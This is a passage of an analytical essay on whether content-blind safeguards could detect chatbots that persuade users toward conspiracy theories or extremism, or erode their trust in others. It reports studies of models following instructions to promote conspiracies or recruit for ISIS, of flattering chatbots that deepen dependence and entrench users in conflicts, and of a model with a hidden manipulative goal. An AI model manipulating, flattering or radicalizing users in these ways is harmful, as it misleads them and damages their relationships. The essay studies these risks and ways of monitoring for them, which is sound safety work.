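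A conversation's length also did not show how much harm it did. The instruction to argue truthfully hardly changed the median length, but it cut the increase in belief by roughly two thirds. One reason is that in about 15% of these conversations the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it.

A guardian would not have noticed a problem from participants' reactions either. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after the arguments in favor.

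Even their public statements revealed little. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and rated how likely they were to share it. Claude and Grok raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in support of the theory rose by only about nine percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Monitoring public posts for signs of radicalization would therefore miss many people whose beliefs had changed.

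The corrections worked very well, and in the first experiment they left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew exactly who had heard false claims and what those claims were, and a content-blind guardian has neither piece of information.

People can believe a conspiracy theory without being extremists, and many of the theories in these experiments, such as those about the moon landing, involve no obvious enemy. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, covers beliefs closer to extremist ideology, but it tests only whether AI can weaken them. Testing the reverse would mean trying to make real people more antisemitic, which would be unethical.

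### Will chatbots argue for terrorism?

Researchers can avoid that ethical problem by leaving people out of the experiment. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked one AI model to persuade another, which played the user, and a third model judged whether the first had tried. They wanted to know whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, so they did not measure whether the attempts would succeed.

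*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, their summary for the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, describes 600 topics that range from the merits of cake to kidnapping people for ransom. When instructed to recruit the user for the terrorist group ISIS, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both sympathetic and coercive arguments. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of requests on clearly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it on harmful examples. Google began working on the problem when the researchers reported it, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme positions less often, by at least 50 percentage points.

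Newer models still vary widely in how often they follow an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, and usually argued against the theory instead.

These tests also show how much sooner a guardian could act if it read the messages. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI evaluator judged whether the chatbot was trying to persuade from its first substantive reply, and agreed with human coders 84% of the time. By then, a clock would have recorded perhaps a minute of ordinary use. The evaluator did have an advantage, because it was given the claim the chatbot was supposed to promote.

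Someone may already have used a chatbot to recruit for political violence. According to *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was ‘groomed’ by Russian chatbot*, a British court heard that a chatbot run by Russia's Wagner mercenaries had "groomed" Dylan Earl, the ringleader of a March 2024 arson attack in East London. An organization that uses a chatbot to persuade people can choose when and how often it writes, and so keep its messages within the range of ordinary use.

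### The crossbow came before the chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and told them he was there to kill the Queen. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. That volume makes it seem, at first, that a message counter could have caught him.

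The judge gave no message count and referred only to "lengthy communications", but the dates in Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, show how late in the events the chatbot conversations began.

| Date in 2021 | What Chail did | What Replika's usage records could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Formed a plan to kill the Queen | Nothing |
| February to April | Applied to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family | Nothing |
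| 9 November | Bought the crossbow online | Nothing |
| 2 December | Joined Replika | A new user |
| 5 December | Told Sarai he was an assassin | A few days of messages |
| 8 to 22 December | Chatted almost every night, according to the BBC | Heavy use at night |
| 25 December | Entered the castle grounds | Use up to about this date |

If the 5,000 messages include Sarai's replies, the two exchanged an average of more than 200 a day. An alarm for heavy use might have gone off in the first or second week of December. By then Chail had owned the crossbow for about a month and had been planning the attack for most of the year. An alarm that compared his usage with his own past usage could not have worked, because he was new to the app. Other lonely people may write hundreds of messages in their first weeks with a companion, and message counts could not have distinguished him from them.

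The alarm could still have been useful if someone had followed it up, since the attack was at least 11 days away. But it would have detected only intense use of a companion app, which is weak evidence of a plot. The messages were much clearer evidence. On 17 December, Chail told Sarai that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen.

The chatbot's influence was also mixed. One psychiatrist told the court that Chail was especially vulnerable to its encouragement, and another thought it might have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the time of the attack, but had formed the plan before he was ill. Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered this, and Hilliard accepted his explanation. If a guardian had locked his account in early December, the encouragement would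 have ended, but he might also not have received the message that led him to give himself up.

### Fewer sources, fewer friends, more private channels

A guardian could look beyond hours of use for signs of narrowing, such as reading fewer sources, dropping old friends or moving conversations to private channels. But narrow sources are normal. Among people who watched political news on YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that more than 70% got at least four fifths of it from a single political category. The typical member of every group, including the centrists, spent over 90% of their news viewing on one category. A rule that flagged people at the four-fifths threshold would therefore flag most of the audience.

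A recent narrowing in what a person watches might be more informative than viewing that has been narrow for years, but the study did not test it as a warning sign. The same change would appear in someone who gives up all news except one favourite programme. A guardian could count the channels a person watches without using their content, but it would need to know what the channels are about to see whether they share an ideology.

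Visits to fringe websites are a better clue, but a guardian that relied on them would miss about nine in ten extremist video views. In Chen and colleagues' data, 9.3% of those views came straight after a visit to an alternative social media site such as Gab or 4chan. This signal also isn't fully content-blind, because someone has to know what people post on those sites.

Withdrawal from friends and family is hard to interpret. Chail was isolated, but his twin sister had left for university in the autumn of 2020 and his grandmother had died. His call records might have shown fewer contacts long before the attack, for reasons unrelated to any ideology. Neither YouTube study measured how accurately withdrawal or a switch to private messaging predicts extremist belief, so a guardian could not use their data to set a sensible threshold for either.

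### Converts and dissidents

People who change their lives for harmless or admirable reasons may show all of these signs. Suppose Maria joins a strict church. She gets up at five to pray with an app, listens to one preacher for hours, joins a private group for members and stops seeing the friends she used to drink with. A dissident in an authoritarian country may read a few banned sources late at night, move to an encrypted messenger and break off contact with friends to protect them. A content-blind guardian would flag both at least as readily as someone joining a violent group.

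Because violent extremists are so rare, most flags would fall on people like Maria. Being flagged could lead to a police visit, the loss of a job or, for the dissident, prison, all far worse than an unwanted break reminder. A government could also use the same signals to find its critics.

A guardian that judges content can also treat too much as suspicious. Chen and colleagues studied extremist channels and a milder category of "alternative" channels, which earlier researchers had classified as potentially harmful. Joe Rogan's popular podcast accounted for 22% of the time participants spent on the alternative category. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concede that any label for their "anti-woke" group will be wrong for some of its members.

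But someone who read Maria's messages could see that she never talks about hurting anyone. A content-blind guardian has no such evidence to clear her. It could ask about her new beliefs, but it has been timing her prayers, so she would have good reason to resent the question.

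## Could a safeguard notice that someone is losing trust in other people?

Usage records are unlikely to show a loss of trust, because a person can see their friends as often as before and still think less of them. In a three-week experiment, a flattering chatbot left people less satisfied with their social lives without detectably changing how much time they spent with others. A safeguard designed to detect social withdrawal would have missed this. People who do withdraw may also have good reason to.

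### Three kinds of lost trust

Anna lost trust in one person, her sister Ruth. Others lose trust in people generally, or in news organizations and public institutions. Someone can lose one of these kinds of trust and keep the rest, so Anna may still lend her neighbour money and believe the evening news.

Researchers measure all three kinds of trust with questionnaires. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which examines whether AI systems can build the kind of trust that romance fraudsters exploit, includes scales for two. Its scale for trust in a particular chat partner covers whether participants felt they could trust that partner and were comfortable sharing personal details. Its scale for trust in people generally uses statements such as "Most people can be relied on to keep their promises." To measure trust in institutions, pollsters usually ask people how much confidence they have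 in newspapers, courts or parliament.

None of these losses has a natural moment for a guardian to step in. If Anna cuts Ruth out of her will, she has by then already stopped trusting Ruth. Someone who loses trust in people in general mostly stops doing things, such as asking a neighbour for help, and that leaves no record. A person who no longer trusts institutions may cancel a newspaper or stay at home on election day, but people also do these things to save money or time.

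### The MIT and OpenAI trial

If hours of use could reveal a loss of trust, heavy users should at least differ socially from light ones. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, looked for such differences in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, combining three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot wrote text, spoke in a neutral voice or spoke in a more engaging one. The conversations were about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant chose. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not trust in other people.

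Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day. Those who used it more tended to end the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and with less human contact. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The trial can't show that time with the chatbot caused any of this. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how participants would have fared over those four weeks without one.

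As with late-night phone use, the link could serve as a warning sign if it were strong enough, but other evidence suggests that hours of use would poorly distinguish people at risk from others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, using factors such as neuroticism, social network size and problematic use.

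A longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and did find a link in both directions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who increased their social use of chatbots felt more emotionally isolated four months later, and people who felt isolated later used chatbots more. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the second link. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the effects were small and that other changes in people's lives could be causing both the isolation and the chatbot use. A guardian therefore couldn't determine from a rise in someone's chatbot use whether their isolation was starting or had come first.

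### What happens when researchers assign the exposure

Two experiments randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or not, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own hours of use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant effect on their social health or relationships.

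UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the other experiment. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. So neither experiment found social harm from regular chatbot use, though both lasted three weeks or less. If harm depends on how the chatbot behaves, averaging over ordinary conversations could also hide it.

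Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from formal and distant to strongly relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The "dose" in the title is the strength of the relationship-seeking behaviour, so recording how long people talked would not have measured it.

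The warmer versions made people more attached to the AI. Participants were sadder when conversations ended, by six points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. These effects were strongest for a moderately warm model and weaker for the warmest one. But warmth had no discernible effect on a combined score for loneliness and social connection.

Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. People were about twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the AI after a month of conversations as after a single one. That comparison is the closest the work comes to testing the effect of exposure time, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

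### The same hours with different results

The clearest evidence against a time-based signal comes from experiments in which everyone followed the same schedule and only some people's attitudes changed.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a questionnaire. Before and after, participants rated how comfortable they felt asking a friend, an acquaintance, an expert or a chatbot for advice. This comfort is close to trust, but people can trust a friend and still feel awkward asking for advice.

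Participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice after using the first two versions, but their comfort with asking friends and experts held steady with the profile-based version. Compared with the version with no information about them, the difference was statistically significant for experts and just missed significance for friends. The conversations were designed to take equally long, so a timer could not have distinguished people who were turning away from human advice from those who were not. This study also had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the decline the conversations caused.

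*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the three-week experiment mentioned at the start. The experiment randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth had no chatbot. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one.

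Satisfaction differed between the flattered and neutral groups by 0.20 standard deviations. Time spent with others differed by 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. If the answers in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the total variation distance would be about 0.08 for satisfaction and 0.01 for time. A guardian with an exact record of the time each participant spent with other people could therefore flag at most about one percentage point more of the flattered group than of the neutral group.

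The researchers suggest that human company lost some of its appeal by comparison. Participants who talked to the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who talked to the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The flattering chatbot's users did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral chatbot's users did, so a guardian looking for events such as a quarrel or a cancelled dinner would have found nothing.

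*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that flattered users became more convinced they were right in a conflict and, as described earlier, less willing to make up. In live chats about a real conflict, their conviction increased by about 25% after eight turns. This suggests that their attitude towards the other person hardened, but the researchers measured trust only in the AI.

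Ibrahim and colleagues tested blame more directly in another experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral one did. The two results may be compatible, because someone can refuse to apologize without thinking worse of the other person. The earlier paper's hypothetical conflicts also compared flattery with a reply that agreed with a crowd's verdict against the user, rather than with a neutral one, so part of the gap may be because frank criticism made people more conciliatory.

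These experiments measured advice-seeking, satisfaction, loneliness or willingness to repair a conflict, so none of them shows that chatbots reduce trust in a particular person or in people generally. Those measures are even less closely related to trust in news and institutions.

### The balance between an AI and other people

A guardian could combine time with an AI and time with people into a single number:

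balance = time with AI / (time with AI + time with people)

If someone's chatbot use rises relative to their contact with people, the chatbot might be replacing friends, which neither measure would show alone. The student experiment gives some reason to distinguish the two kinds of contact, since texting a person helped but texting a chatbot did not.

In the invented figures below, four people each start with two hours of AI use and 18 hours of human contact a week, so AI use makes up 10% of the combined hours. Some weeks later, that share has risen to 45% for all four.

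| What has happened | Hours with AI | Hours with people | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI acquaintance has turned Anna against Ruth | 14 | 17 | 45% |
| A man is at home with a long illness | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| A student has moved to a city where she knows nobody | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| A woman is preparing to leave a violent partner | 10 | 12 | 45% |

Only Anna is losing trust because of a persuader, yet she has kept the most human contact. Ruth accounted for just one of her 18 hours. To notice Ruth's absence, the guardian would need a separate record for each person in Anna's life. If the acquaintance were human, the 14 hours with him would count as time with people. Anna's balance would then fall from 10% to about 6%, assuming she still spent two hours with a chatbot, and she would look more sociable than before.

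The man who is ill may depend on the chatbot for company he can't get elsewhere. The student's balance will probably recover when she makes friends, and she would learn nothing new from a warning about isolation. The guardian could ask people about moves and illnesses, or wait a few weeks before reacting, but waiting would give a persuader more time.

#### What the guardian would have to collect

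The guardian would need usage times from every chatbot a person uses, along with calls and messages from every app they use to contact other people. Even that would leave out conversations at home or at work. To estimate those, a phone would have to record its location, detect nearby phones or listen for voices, and listening for voices comes close to recording content.

Much of this information also belongs to other people. Ruth never agreed to let a program count how often her sister answers her calls. A list of contacts can reveal an affair, a clinic or a lawyer, even without any record of what was said. The phone could calculate the balance without sending the list anywhere, which would reduce the risk of a leak or misuse by a company, but this would not help someone whose partner regularly goes through their phone.

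Counting contacts can also mislead when an AI writes the messages. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and apparently sent them almost word for word. Claude also supplied emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. A guardian would record frequent contact with a partner, even though the user was leaving much of the relationship to Claude.

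### When distrust is justified

The case of the woman preparing to leave her partner shows a more serious problem than a false alarm. Suppose he reads her letters, controls her money and has told her for years that this is normal. She describes a quarrel to a chatbot late one night, and it tells her that his behaviour sounds controlling. Over the next month she talks to it more, avoids his family, stops believing his apologies and rightly loses trust in him.

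Her record could match that of someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to fear a harmless husband. Both may write for hours at night and ignore repeated calls from one number. The two cases differ in what the husband did, so even better data on the hours would not show whether he really controls the money.

An intervention could put her in danger. If the guardian encouraged her to reconnect with the people she had been avoiding, it would push her back towards him. If it alerted a family member she had chosen as a contact in better times, that person could be the man she was trying to leave. Even an on-screen message about unusual chatbot use might prompt him to ask what she had been discussing. An unwanted break reminder takes most users a few seconds, but the average harm from a false flag has to include cases like hers.

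Reading the conversation would help with some of the extreme cases. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude treated technical glitches, social media activity and coincidences as proof of conspiracies against the user, some involving relatives or colleagues. Someone reading these conversations could see that a glitch is poor evidence of a plot. They typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more, but a frank and useful conversation about an abusive marriage could easily be as long.

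Even the full text of a chat may not show who is right in an ordinary conflict, because the chatbot gets only one person's account, and its agreement with that person proves little. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided against the person asking, the models still endorsed that person's actions 51% of the time on average. A guardian that relied on another model's opinion of Ruth could have the same bias. The allegation that ChatGPT told Jacob Irwin his mother could not understand his work was easier to judge because doctors later found that he was psychotic, but most family disagreements never get an outside assessment like that.

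### Could a warning make people too suspicious?

A guardian that can't tell which distrust is justified could still warn users that someone may be trying to manipulate them. But labelling a reply as coming from an AI seems to do little. In the flattery paper's experiment with 801 people, some participants were told that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human. Flattery had much the same effect on their willingness to reconcile either way.

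Stronger warnings can change beliefs, but they may also make people doubt things that are true. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton, Blair and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in both false and true headlines. Labels on particular false headlines reduced belief in those headlines without making people more doubtful of unlabelled ones. A content-blind guardian can't attach such labels, because someone has to judge the claim first.

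Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found a similar problem with warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic videos or recordings made with AI. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), warnings did not make people better at recognizing fake political videos, but made them more likely to dismiss real ones. Seeing a deepfake may also affect trust in the news. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left many viewers uncertain rather than deceived, and that this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media.

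These experiments involved headlines and videos, not friends or relatives, so they show only that general suspicion can spread beyond its proper target. But even a small side effect would matter if most warnings went to people who were in no danger. Suppose a guardian warns 50,000 users, of whom 1,200 are being turned against someone without good reason. If the warning helps 10% of those 1,200 and makes 1% of the other 48,800 wrongly suspicious of a friend or relative, it helps 120 people and harms 488.

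The warning could also work against Anna directly. By the fourth week, her acquaintance has suggested that Ruth is helping with their mother's paperwork for selfish reasons. If a message then warns Anna that someone close to her may be manipulating her, she will probably think of Ruth.

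## Could asking people what they believe replace the missing action?

A guardian could ask people what they believe and start a safeguard when it finds an unusual change in their answers. These belief checks reveal changes of mind that people's actions do not. But one person's answers vary so much that only large changes stand out, and a large change may be for the better.

Asking people what they believe works much better for groups than for individuals. Researchers can detect a shift of one percentage point by comparing tens of thousands of a persuader's users with similar people who had no contact with it, but they can't tell whose mind changed.

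### How a belief check might work for Anna

Suppose a guardian had already been asking Anna about the people close to her before she met the acquaintance.

1. Baseline question: Anna rates her trust in Ruth and a few friends from 0 to 10, and gives Ruth an 8. A scale works better than a yes-or-no question because a belief can weaken or strengthen without the person changing sides, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out.
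2. Repeated question: the guardian asks for the same ratings every Sunday.
3. Expected natural drift: Anna's earlier answers show that her ratings usually move up or down by about a point.
4. Threshold: the guardian treats a fall of three points from the baseline as unusual.
5. Response: it tells Anna that her rating has fallen, asks what has changed and suggests that she talk it over with a friend.

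Over the six weeks, Anna rates Ruth 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The guardian raises the alarm in the fourth week, before Anna starts to ignore Ruth's calls. If the guardian compared each answer only with the previous one, it would never react, because Anna's rating falls by only one point a week.

Crossing the threshold is a trigger, as the payment order was for the bank. But the guardian has no payment to hold back, so it can do little more than talk to Anna.

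The example also assumes that the guardian knew to ask about Ruth. Since it can't read the conversation, it has to choose its questions in advance. That is easiest for mood, because the same question suits everyone, and people in the phone studies answered several such surveys a day. Political opinions are harder, since a persuader could pick any of hundreds of issues. In most of the experiments described below, researchers asked about the belief or choice they had told the AI to influence, but a real guardian would often ask about the wrong one.

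### The change that would have happened anyway

Anna might have lost some trust in Ruth even if she had never met the acquaintance. The guardian therefore needs to estimate the part of the change that the persuader caused:

induced change = observed change − change expected without the persuader

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give a formal version of this comparison. A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. The researchers take the items a user picks while using the system and value each one twice, once by the preferences the user has developed and once by the preferences the user would have had without the system. The distance between the two paths is the sum of the differences:

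distance = sum of (value under induced preferences − value under natural preferences)

Suppose a user would naturally value a political video at 3 points. After a month of recommendations, the user values such videos at 9 points and watches ten of them. Each video adds the 6-point difference, so the distance is 60. If the system had not changed the user's preferences, the distance would be zero.

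Nobody can observe the same user both with and without the system, so researchers have to assume the natural path. Ideally, it would show how preferences develop when someone has access to all the content and time to take it in. Carroll and colleagues approximate this with a recommender that shows items at random. They also assume they know how people choose between items given their preferences, and they train a model on past choices to predict how those preferences will change.

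The researchers tested the method only on simulated users. A recommender trained purely for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its users' choices scored −1.09 when judged by their natural preferences. When they penalized the recommender for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by natural preferences rose to 4.57.

A guardian of beliefs has no equivalent of the random recommender, because a chatbot that gave random replies would not be holding a conversation. The guardian could extrapolate from Anna's own past answers, which assumes that nothing else in her life would have changed, or use the answers of similar people, which assumes that their family relationships develop like hers. If Ruth did behave badly that month, the guardian would wrongly attribute the effect to the acquaintance with either method.

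### What people's ratings show that their actions do not

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how much a guardian could miss by waiting for an action. The experiments included 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, split about equally between public policy, finance and health. Each participant rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100, or divided an imaginary sum between two funds, before and after talking to the model or reading one-sided cards. They could then commit part of a bonus by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen funds or paying for a trial of a food supplement.

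The table compares the cards with the version of the model instructed to manipulate. The figures for reversed views include only people who started on the opposite side.

| Domain | Reversed their view after cards | Reversed their view after the model | Committed money after cards | Committed money after the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
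| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

Views changed more than behaviour in every domain, and the difference in money was statistically significant only in finance. On policy, the model raised the share of people willing to sign a petition from 34% to 40%. A safeguard triggered by donations would have missed most of the people whose views on policy had changed. Because the cards were persuasive too, the table shows only what the conversation added to their effect.

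Manipulative tactics did not reliably indicate who had been persuaded. Some were associated with more belief change and others with less, and none was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss a practical question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or helpful. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with the size of the belief change, and only weakly (0.14).

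They also asked four AI models to predict each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so even the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. Shen and colleagues conclude that models underestimate how much people change, but their figures are mixed. The average change was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 6.1. Information about participants' backgrounds and personalities did not consistently help. Today's models are much stronger and may predict better, but a guardian that asks people what they believe doesn't have to predict it.

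A survey should ask about the belief rather than the persuader. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated a neutral AI and a manipulative one similarly, so asking them "Is this assistant trying to influence you?" would have revealed little.

### How much one person's answers vary

The changes measured by Shen and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the median change was close to zero. Many people's ratings hardly changed, while a few changed a lot. Everyone had talked to an AI between the two ratings, so natural drift alone may be smaller. But if drift is about that large, a guardian has to set a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms.

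Suppose harmless changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 22 points, and the guardian flags any fall of more than 44. It then flags 2.3% of harmless cases. If a persuader lowers someone's trust by 50 points, as in Anna's case, and the same random variation is added, the guardian flags the case 61% of the time. A flag is about 27 times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one. The ratio was at most 1.5 for the measures of screen time and phone use discussed earlier.

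Even so, if one person in a thousand is losing trust in this way, only 2.6% of the flags are correct. The guardian could repeat the question a few days later to everyone it flagged. If the random variation is independent each time, 42% of the people flagged twice are true cases, although the guardian now catches only 37% of all true cases. Asking again removes flags caused by careless answers or bad days, but not flags on people who changed their minds for a good reason, because they will give the same answer again.

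Small changes remain hard to detect. The same rule flags only 6% of cases in which a persuader moves someone by 10 points, a larger shift than most of the political conversations described earlier produced on average. Belief checks are therefore better suited to detecting a collapse of trust or mood than a slight change in how someone feels about a candidate.

### Objections to belief checks

#### Learning also changes beliefs

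A person's rating may change because they have learned something. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that follow a user's views over many sessions, distinguishes changes of opinion based on new facts from uninformed ones. A content-blind guardian can't make this distinction because it doesn't know which facts the user has learned.

The way a person's preferences would develop without an AI's influence isn't always better either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence as a departure from how those preferences would develop if the AI did nothing. They acknowledge that a system barred from such influence could not help people improve on that development, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In one of their examples, an AI turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and they show that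 the same mathematics can also describe influence that most people would welcome.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far an AI system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs, and considering whether the person later approves of the outcome. Considering later approval would help someone who comes to regret a change, but Anna would approve of hers.

For public issues, deliberative polls offer a better standard of comparison. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses it in small groups and questions experts with opposing views. Pollsters record the citizens' opinions before and after. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls to judge the influence of six AI models. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to a model either about policy proposals from the polls or,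 as a control, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the conversations about travel did not.

This suggests that ordinary chatbots, with no instruction to persuade, may change minds partly by informing people. But unlike the chatbots, the deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that polls go out of date and that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll. Deliberative polls also can't show what someone should think about a private matter, such as Anna's view of her sister.

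In personal matters, it is best to keep the response mild, such as by asking people why they changed their mind. Someone with good reasons loses little by explaining them.

#### People may not answer truthfully

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people's reports of their own beliefs can be biased and don't always match what they do. Someone drawn to an extremist group has a reason to lie to a program that might alert their family. A persuader can also coach the answers, for instance by telling Anna to keep giving Ruth an 8.

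But coaching is difficult at the start. In the second week Anna still trusts Ruth and has no reason to lie for a man she has just met, so her early answers are probably more honest than her later ones. Honesty also depends on what happens after a low score. If people learn that it gets their account locked, they will stop giving low scores.

#### The questions may alter the answers

Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research showing that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. For instance, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, even though the two numbers are equivalent. If a guardian asks Anna every Sunday how much she trusts Ruth, Anna may start looking for reasons to doubt Ruth, which is what the acquaintance wants.

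The guardian could ask less often and include questions about many other people. It could also ask a random share of its users nothing for several months, then ask them and compare their answers with everyone else's. That would show how much the questions change answers on average, but not how much they changed Anna's.

#### The record is dangerous to hold

A history of someone's political beliefs could harm them as much as a false flag for extremism if an employer or a government obtained it. Such histories would also be useful to a persuader, because they show which voters have begun to waver and on which issues. A guardian that collected them to prevent manipulation could make manipulation much easier if they leaked.

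The program could keep the answers on the user's phone and delete all but the baseline, but as with records of contacts, this would not protect against someone who can unlock the phone. The guardian could ask only about mood, but then it could not detect political persuasion. For political beliefs, the safest course is probably to study groups and keep no individual records.

### Comparing groups instead of individuals

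A random comparison group largely solves the problem of the natural path. If researchers choose at random who uses a chatbot, both groups live through the same election campaign and read the same news. Both also answer the same questions, so any effect of the questions should be similar in each group. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance then comes from the chatbot.

Kanwal and Tran describe a study of this kind from before the 2018 US elections, in which researchers randomly selected people to give up Facebook. These people followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. In another experiment, with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed in their posts.

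The same method can test a safeguard. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Some saw warnings that named the AI's tactics and its likely goal, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards that goal than those of people who saw no warnings. The researchers needed only the ratings to find that the warnings worked, although the warnings themselves relied on reading the conversation.

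#### How many people a comparison needs

The smaller the shift, the more people researchers have to ask. Suppose a share p₁ of the comparison group supports a candidate and a share p₂ of the chatbot's users does. The standard formula is:

people per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real shift. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it will detect a real shift of the assumed size four times out of five.

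For a shift from 50% to 51%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people per group.

| Shift from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 39,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 10 percentage points | 385 |

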